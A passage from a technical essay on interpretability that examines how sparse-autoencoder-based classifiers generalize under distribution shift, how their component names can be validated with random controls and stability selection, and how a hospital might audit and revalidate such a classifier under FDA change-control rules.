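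They also tested whether shortcuts caused the poor transfer. For three of the affected tasks, a language model ranked eight components by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant component raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024 for the living room task and by 0.052 for a task on matching questions with answers. They concluded that the third task, recognizing politicians, needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so removing components with less relevant descriptions does not solve the transfer problem.

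A test that counts only false alarms would miss the failure in French, because an inactive component produces no false alarms. Similarly, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a component can correctly reject unfamiliar images and still detect its own concept poorly.

A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post by the two lead researchers, objected that even an ideal SAE could lose this comparison. The tests used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent every task's concept there. A complex concept may also involve more components than the classifier is allowed to use, while a probe on raw activations can combine any number of weak signals. These are good reasons not to treat the results as a test of whether SAEs describe a model correctly, but anyone who builds a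 classifier for such a task on SAE components still loses accuracy.

Newer SAEs have not reversed the result. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with the same eight shifted data sets, and probes on raw activations still did better. The researchers then trained SAEs with 30% of the input tokens replaced by an ellipsis, to break up combinations of words that usually occur together. This raised the average AUC on shifted data by about 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

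*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap, without any shift, on artificial activations whose true components are known. Probes on the activations detected the components with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A high F1 score requires both few false alarms and few missed positives. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs did not fully separate it.

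However, raw activations are not always a safe alternative. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, two inputs with different labels can have the same activations, and no probe can separate them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that, in this case, linear probes too can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

### Better results in other languages

The main evidence for SAE classifiers on text comes from studies that combined information from all tokens. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting requests related to biological weapons. The team trained classifiers on synthetic requests and tested them on others translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The SAE classifier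 had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier on raw activations. It had no advantage on requests written by people.

Their SAE was trained on far more biology text than usual, which improved the results on synthetic data. They also represented each request by each component's highest activation over all tokens, and did the same with each entry of the raw activations. This is a poor baseline because a concept in raw activations usually depends on several entries at once, and taking each entry's highest value discards the information about which values occurred together, as in the earlier example of two documents with the same maxima.

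Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters. When ordinary probes used only the last token, SAE classifiers that also used only the last token won on 2.2% of tasks, and ones that used the highest activation over all tokens won on 19.6%. Then they gave the ordinary probes access to all tokens through

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}.$$

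Here x_t is the raw activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe detects. With this probe available, the SAE classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent successes had therefore come from using more tokens rather than from the components.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. They detected toxic text in five languages with public SAEs for Gemma 2. They summed each component's activations over the text, set each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and gave the classifiers all the components. These classifiers had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on raw activations, but the probes used only the last token.

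Classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15–20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Even so, they did better on the original texts than on English translations of them. This suggests that the components carry some information across languages, but the study does not show that they carry more of it than raw activations would with equal access to the text. Classifiers that used a small selection of components had a higher average F1 across languages than those that used the full code, and their scores varied less.

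These results may be consistent with the failure on "living room". That task depended on one phrase, and its best component was specific to English. A classifier that uses thousands of components can rely on those that work in several languages, but auditing it then means checking thousands of weights.

### Mixed results on images

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and linear classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then tested the classifiers on other images of the same classes. Their classifiers used a single vector for each image, so tokens cannot explain the differences in their results. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when SAE codes replaced the original vectors.

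| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Photographs selected to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalization. On DINOv2, the SAE helped with three of the four kinds of unfamiliar images, but the loss on art was so large that the average over all four was 0.9 points lower with the SAE. The averages for CLIP and ResNet were also lower. Olson and colleagues also note that more tuning might have improved the classifiers built on the original vectors.

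Even if a classifier built on SAE features does hold up better under distribution shift, the gain may not depend on what the SAE has learned. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random components can match trained ones in sparse probing. A fair test would therefore also compare against an SAE with random directions.

Poor reconstruction can show that an SAE is unreliable on an input before it does harm. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAEs to adjust CLIP's image classifications, and went back to ordinary CLIP when the SAE left too much of the variance unexplained. This avoided much of the damage on unfamiliar images and kept most of the gains where reconstruction was good. The same check might not catch a failure like the one on "living room", since other components might reconstruct the French text well.

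### Removing components tied to the training domain

One remedy for a component that responds to how the data were collected is to find and remove it. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried this when predicting from microscope images of prostate tissue whether a patient's cancer would return within five years. They trained an SAE with 3,840 components on images of the same tissue from two procedures. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the procedures apart and removed the components that most strongly indicated the second. They trained the cancer classifier only on images from the first procedure.

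The table gives AUCs averaged over five seeds. The unfamiliar images came from four other ways of preparing or scanning the tissue, and I list the set labelled "thin" separately.

| Images | Original vectors | All components | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar procedures | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Unfamiliar: "thin" | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Unfamiliar: other three | 0.617 | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.633 |

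With all its components, the SAE did better than the original vectors on familiar images but worse on average on unfamiliar ones, entirely because of the "thin" set. Removing 3,500 components raised the average on unfamiliar images above that of the original vectors. The "thin" set remained a problem, so comparing two procedures apparently misses some components that a third can disturb.

The best number of components to remove was also different for images from familiar procedures (256) and unfamiliar ones (3,500), so a hospital would need labelled images from its own procedure to choose. Some of the gain may come from just using fewer components. The main comparison with removing components at random measures how the images cluster, not how well the classifier predicts cancer.

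### Why retraining and shift need a joint test

Classifiers that differ only in their random seed can be equally accurate on familiar inputs yet behave differently on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Ordinary validation cannot distinguish these models, so which one a developer gets depends on an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

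D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with failures that are built into the data. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. Every training run therefore learns the same flaw. With underspecification, some runs fail on new inputs and others do not. They found such differences between seeds in systems for images, medical data and language.

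Retraining an SAE can have this effect even if the classifier's own training has a single best solution. Suppose a concept and an irrelevant cue both have the value 1 for every positive training example and −1 for every negative one. One SAE has two components that track the concept and one that tracks the cue, and a retrained SAE has one for the concept and two for the cue. The classifier has to reproduce the labels with the smallest sum of squared weights, so each of the three components in either SAE gets a weight of 1/3.

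Both classifiers are perfect on familiar data. If the cue then reverses, their scores for a positive example are

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac13=\tfrac13\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac13-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=-\tfrac13.$$

The two classifiers make the same predictions on familiar data, so comparing them there would not reveal that the second gets every input wrong after the shift, while the first still gets them all right.

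Witte and colleagues' results suggest that such differences occur in practice, but on a smaller scale. For classifiers trained on the original vectors, the standard deviation of the AUC across seeds was 0.003 on the training procedure but 0.015 on the "thin" set. With all SAE components, it was 0.004 on the training procedure and 0.015 on the "thick" set. With 3,500 components removed, it was below 0.002 on every set. The remaining loss on the "thin" set was therefore consistent across seeds, as it would be if the data or the components caused it. It is unclear whether the SAE was also retrained for each seed, so these figures may understate the effect of retraining.

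Different training samples can have a similar effect. Heindrich and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on ten random samples of SQuAD. The probes had similar directions, but their accuracy on the other data sets varied widely. A small difference in direction can cause this. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.20) have a cosine of 0.98 and give almost the same scores if the input's second entry is always near zero in training. If that entry rises to 5 on new inputs, the score from the second set of weights rises by 1 while the first stays the same.

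The studies of text classifiers provide little evidence about retrained SAEs, because Kantamneni et al., Heindrich et al. and Gallifant et al. relied mainly on Gemma Scope, and Smith et al. started from it too. Another training run might have produced a "living room" component that also works in French, or no such component. To find out, researchers would have to train several SAEs, refit the classifier on each, and compare the classifiers' decisions on familiar and shifted inputs.

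*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) did a similar joint test for a method that selects a few input features. It used images of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but not in the test. A change to training improved both accuracy on the test images and the overlap between the features selected in different runs. This overlap is easy to measure because the input features are the same in every run, whereas SAE components would first have to be matched across runs.

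## What should an audit check before relying on such a classifier?

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find messages in which patients report side effects of a medicine. The classifier reads each message with a frozen language model, turns the model's activations into an SAE code with 16,384 entries, and gives weights to 20 of them. Staff see the names of the components behind each decision. An auditor has to check several claims about this system that sound alike but need different evidence.

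| Claim | Main test | Independent SAE runs |
|---|---|---|
| This frozen system performs well | Measure its errors on new labelled messages | One |
| This component drives the decision | Remove it and count the decisions that change | One |
| This component means X | Compare its activations with the presence of X in new text | One |
| The model contains X | Look for X in several SAEs and in random controls | Several |
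| No such component exists | Search several SAEs of different sizes, using examples of X | Several |

### Why some claims need several runs

A test on new messages measures the performance of one fixed classifier, including any effect the seed had on it. With 2,000 messages and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. Tests of what an SAE component does or means are also specific to that SAE, so their results no longer apply once someone replaces it.

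Claiming that the base model contains X goes beyond claiming that the classifier works. Whether an SAE has a component for X depends on the model, the training text and the seed, and a single run cannot separate their effects. If five independent runs all produce a matching component, the probability that it reappears in a given run is probably above 0.55, because a component with a probability of 0.55 would appear in all five only 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the probability is at least 0.95 would take 59 runs without a miss. Even then, the component may come from the training method rather than from what the model learned, so the auditor also needs controls, such as SAEs trained on a randomly weighted model.

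It is harder to establish that X is absent than that it is present. If a component for X appears in a quarter of all runs, there is a 24% chance that it will appear in none of five runs. If the dictionary is too small, the component may never appear.

Often the auditor needs to settle only a narrower claim, and one run is enough for that. For example, the hospital may want to know that its classifier does not rely on patients' ethnicity. The auditor can train a probe to predict ethnicity from all 20 activations, since several components can carry this information together even if none is named for it. If the probe does no better than guessing, the 20 components contain little of this information in a form that such a probe can use. The auditor can also compare the classifier's error rates between ethnic groups.

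### Random controls for a good score

A classifier with a high score may seem to confirm that its components stand for real concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this inference with SAEs of 73,728 components on Gemma 2 2B. They kept parts of some SAEs random throughout training:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
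- With a frozen encoder, the detectors stay random, and only their thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can learn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

On probes that use a single component, the controls had an accuracy of 0.69 and fully trained SAEs had 0.72. On a test of how well descriptions predict activations, the controls scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs scored 0.90. The next table gives more detailed results for particular SAE types and sparsity levels. The goal of causal editing, as in Gupte and colleagues' tests, is to change one fact without affecting others.

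| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| One-component probe (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, but this holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction unrelated to that start. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing.

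The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for a classifier, because the classifier uses the encoder's output, not the decoder. Random detectors achieved about three quarters of the trained SAE's accuracy gain over guessing, which gives 0.50. A large dictionary makes this possible. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given concept typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, over four times the typical size for a single random direction. Even a weak relation to the label can be enough for a useful probe.

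These results suggest that accuracy is poor evidence for the components' names, since a classifier on random components could also perform well. They don't undermine the claim that the hospital's classifier performs well. The auditor should fit the same kind of classifier to a random dictionary of equal size, using the same selection procedure, and measure how much accuracy and how many testable names are lost. Repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels is a useful second control because it shows how well the procedure can appear to perform by finding accidental patterns among thousands of components.

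Reconstruction is not much better evidence. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations with 3,200 known directions of very unequal frequency. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### Benchmark scores as evidence

A developer may also cite an SAE's benchmark results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines six scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, and recommends against using two of those scores.

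Spurious correlation removal (SCR) resembles what an auditor does after finding an unfair component. It trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the SAE components most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data, an SAE built to be perfect scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs at the standard setting of ten removed components. With 500 components removed, the SAEs closest to the ground truth tended to score worst.

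The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test removes the components that matter most to a probe for one class and checks that probes for related classes still work. At the test's standard setting, its score did not correlate with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. When the test removed 50 or more components, the score fell as training progressed, as if training made the SAE worse.

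Sparse probing averaged over 113 tasks was the most reliable score. With one-component probes, repeated measurements of one SAE varied so little that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would exceed the noise. The older version, which uses five data sets, needs a difference of 0.035. These thresholds account for noise in the test but not for variation between training runs. In a comparison of four variants of one SAE type, with three seeds each, a different variant scored best on the older one-component test for every seed. Any such score also describes a whole dictionary, whereas the hospital depends on 20 components.

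### How one system tested its names

Shen (*SAE-Audit*, 2026) built a classifier much like the hospital's. It reads the registered plan of a clinical trial and predicts whether the trial will end early. The base model is Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE of 65,536 components. The classifier gives weights to 162 of these, each recorded only as present or absent. Shen also gives the components' names and their past association with the outcome to a larger language model. This raises the larger model's balanced accuracy from 61.0% to 71.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

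A language model received six passages that activate a component and six that do not, and proposed two names for the component. A second model received only the names and had to pick out the passages that activate the component from twelve new ones. The better name passed if it led to at most one error, or to two errors of the same kind. Of 11,082 components, 1,772 (16%) got a passing name.

A test with only twelve passages is lenient. A mediocre name that is right about each passage 75% of the time would pass in about 26% of attempts, and more often if the test counts only the better of two names. Shen's later, more careful test used separate texts for proposing names, choosing between them and scoring them, and the scoring used 20 passages. It also included two controls, the base model's own neurons and a random dictionary with as many components as the SAE.

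| Components used by the classifier | Names that pass | Names that pass the harder test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 46% | 25% | 64.8% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% | 56.9% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 62.9% |

All 162 SAE components had passed the earlier test, but fewer than half passed this one. Some had probably passed the first time by chance. Chance may not explain the whole drop, though, because the components also received new names and the new passages came from whole trial plans instead of only the eligibility rules.

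The comparison with the controls somewhat favours the SAE, because its classifier could choose only from components that already had a passing name, while the neurons and random directions were not preselected. The SAE also did better in a comparison without this advantage. Shen used 167 attributes that experts had marked in trial plans, such as pregnancy or allergy, and looked for the best single component for each. SAE components detected 58 of the attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons. The SAE therefore seems to provide more nameable components, although the random dictionary's classifier was almost as accurate.

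In the standard test, the active passages are those on which the component is most active. The harder test includes weak activations. It is more relevant here because the classifier records a component as present if it is among the 24 most active on any token, whether its activation is weak or strong. Only about 40 of the 162 names are dependable under the harder test.

In one of Shen's own examples, an explanation cites a component labeled "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" as evidence that a trial will be completed, but the passage that activated this component most was "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

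The same example shows how a short list of reasons can hide what decided the case. The classifier multiplies the odds of early termination by a factor for each component present. The five listed components contribute

$$1.25\times1.25\times0.65\times0.70\times0.78\approx0.55,$$

which on its own predicts completion. The other 30 components together contribute a factor of 1.92. This raises the odds to 1.06, so the classifier predicts termination.

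Shen also tested whether the cited passages affect the predictions. Deleting them changed the predicted probability 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages of similar length. For two large language models' explanations of their own answers, the ratios were only 1.4 and 1.2. This is good evidence that the cited passages matter to the classifier, but it doesn't test the names. Shen used a single SAE at one layer, so the study provides no evidence about what would return after retraining.

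### Finding the inputs that a component misses

A component can also stay inactive on a message that fits its name, as the "living room" component did on French text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such misses in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million components. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a component, without describing the component, and had the model write ten similar passages. A component's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

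Among 1,347 components whose descriptions predicted activations at least 90% of the time, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Flaws in the new passages apparently don't explain these low scores, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a component as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The results may not hold for rare components or those that stop responding when the surrounding text is cut short, because the method excludes both. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with larger dictionaries.

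*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that ranks components by how often a classifier is wrong when they are active. Five doctoral students tried it, and some could not reproduce a component's behaviour with their own examples. Copying a displayed snippet into the tool can give different activations because the rest of the document is missing. The hospital's auditor should therefore test component names on whole messages.

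### Selecting components that hold up in new samples

The hospital's 20 components may depend on which labelled messages its developers happened to have. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced a method, also called stability selection, that tests for this. It was introduced for problems such as finding relevant genes. An auditor draws a random half of the labelled examples, runs the usual selection of components on it, and records which ones are chosen. After many repetitions, the auditor keeps the components chosen in at least a share π of the halves.

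Let p be the number of components, q the average number chosen from one half, and V the number of kept components that have no relation to the label. Under two assumptions,

$$\mathbb E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With p = 16,384, q = 50 and π = 0.9, the bound is 2,500/(0.8 · 16,384), or about 0.19, so the final selection contains at most 0.19 false components on average. Doubling q, the number of components chosen from each half, raises the bound to 0.76. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends a π between 0.6 and 0.9.

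Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, with 4,088 gene measurements each. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes across samples, so only those six could be related to the outcome. Ordinary selection, with its penalty chosen for accurate prediction, included 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often each was selected using random halves of the samples, at least four of the six stood out clearly from the shuffled ones.

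One assumption is that the selection does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The other is that the unrelated components are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the selection probabilities. SAE codes clearly violate this. If 10,000 of the hospital's components are never active on patient messages, no procedure can select them, but they still count towards p. Excluding them raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.49. An unrelated component that closely resembles a relevant one is also much more likely to be selected than the other unrelated components.

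Shah and Samworth removed the need for both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011). Their version splits the examples into two halves and uses both. It limits the expected number of kept components that would rarely be selected from a single half, whether or not they are related to the label. This guarantee is weaker but more realistic for an SAE.

Near-copies also cause the opposite problem. If two components carry the same information and one of them is selected at random on each half, both have a selection share of about 0.5 and neither is kept. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that one can instead record how often at least one member of a group is selected.

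Stability selection requires the same p components in every repetition, so a hospital that retrains the SAE each time must first match the components to a reference dictionary. Even then, a component that returns in 75% of runs and is selected in 95% of those has a share of only 0.71, so it would fail a threshold of 0.9 despite its strong relation to the label. The bound also does not cover matching errors, so after retraining the shares are better treated as descriptive than as a guarantee. Stability selection does not rule out shortcuts either. If the question marks in Smith and colleagues' early data had gone unnoticed, a component for them would have passed easily.

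### A procedure for the hospital's classifier

The hospital should start by recording the exact version of everything that affects a decision: the base model, the layer, the SAE, the rule that combines tokens, the 20 weights and the threshold. It should store each component's name with the passages that support it. It also needs labelled messages, say 2,000, that nobody uses for training, selection or naming. It should set acceptable limits before seeing any results.

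Next, the hospital trains several more SAEs, for example five, each from a new random start and on a new sample of text. For each SAE, it selects components and fits a classifier. It also refits the classifier on the original SAE with resampled messages, to separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the labelled examples.

The comparison of predictions should focus on the messages that report side effects. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 messages do, and the old and new classifiers each miss ten of them and raise no false alarms. If they miss a different ten, they disagree on only 1% of all messages but on 20% of the real reports. The hospital should also fit an ordinary probe to the raw activations. If the probe finds many more reports, the hospital is missing side effects in exchange for readable names.

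After comparing predictions, the auditor matches the 20 components across runs and checks which have no counterpart. For each unmatched component, the auditor removes the components that the new classifier uses instead, to see whether they affect the same messages as the old one. Even well-matched components should not keep their old names automatically. The auditor has new names written from recent messages and tests them on other messages, including some that activate the component weakly and some that fit the name but might not activate it.

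The hospital then repeats the main tests on messages that come from another clinic, are in other languages, contain spelling mistakes or discuss newly approved medicines. It should test every version of the classifier, since versions that agree on familiar messages can differ on unfamiliar ones. The worst result is as important as the average, because the hospital will use only one version.

Once the system is in use, no test set will cover everything that patients write. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use SAE codes to recognize unfamiliar images. For every class c and layer l, they store the average code μ of the training images. A new image with code z and predicted class ĉ gets the score

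$$S=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,l}\|},$$

which is the average cosine similarity over the set of layers L. A low score means that the image activates other components than its supposed class usually does. On images of unfamiliar kinds of objects, the method had an average AUC of 0.924 with one image classifier and 0.896 with another, slightly better than seven existing methods.

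The error rates are still considerable. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the first classifier's detector missed 26% of unfamiliar ones on average, and 84% in the hardest data set. If a text version did equally well and 100 of 10,000 messages were unfamiliar, it would flag about 74 of them, along with 495 ordinary messages. The hospital's task may be harder. An image class such as a breed of dog has a fairly uniform code, but "no side effect reported" covers almost anything, so that class's average code may resemble few actual messages. Staff should therefore also label a small random sample of messages every month, which can reveal failures that no detector flags.

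### What should trigger a new validation?

The extent of a new validation depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Error rates |
| Classifier weights, with the same SAE | Error rates, changed decisions and removal tests |
| SAE, with the same base model | The above, plus matching and new names |
| Base model | Everything, and reconstruction error if the old SAE stays |
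| New clinic, language or medicine | Error rates and name tests on the new messages |
| More errors or flagged messages than agreed | Error rates on a new labelled sample, then a search for the cause |

One example of such rules is the predetermined change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The previous version (2024) divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. These are recommendations, so manufacturers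 may use another approach that complies with the law.

The August 2025 text is final, and in September 2026 Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* still described it as the FDA's guidance for AI. By then, an international forum of device regulators had published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for software in general. That guidance assumes that the intended use stays the same. The FDA (2026) has since asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after approval. Its discussion paper sets no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

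StarFish Medical, a device design company, summarizes an example from the FDA's guidance in which software raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model on new data to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity stays within a preset margin. If the manufacturer cannot follow the plan, or wants a change the plan does not describe, it would normally have to make a new submission.

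Targets like these test whether the retrained system performs well. A retrained SAE classifier could meet them even if its components had changed and their names were outdated, so a manufacturer that shows doctors those names as reasons would have to add limits for them to its plan. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that few AI devices have such a plan, and only 72% of the plans studied included all four elements the FDA recommends: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an assessment of their impact and a plan for notifying users.
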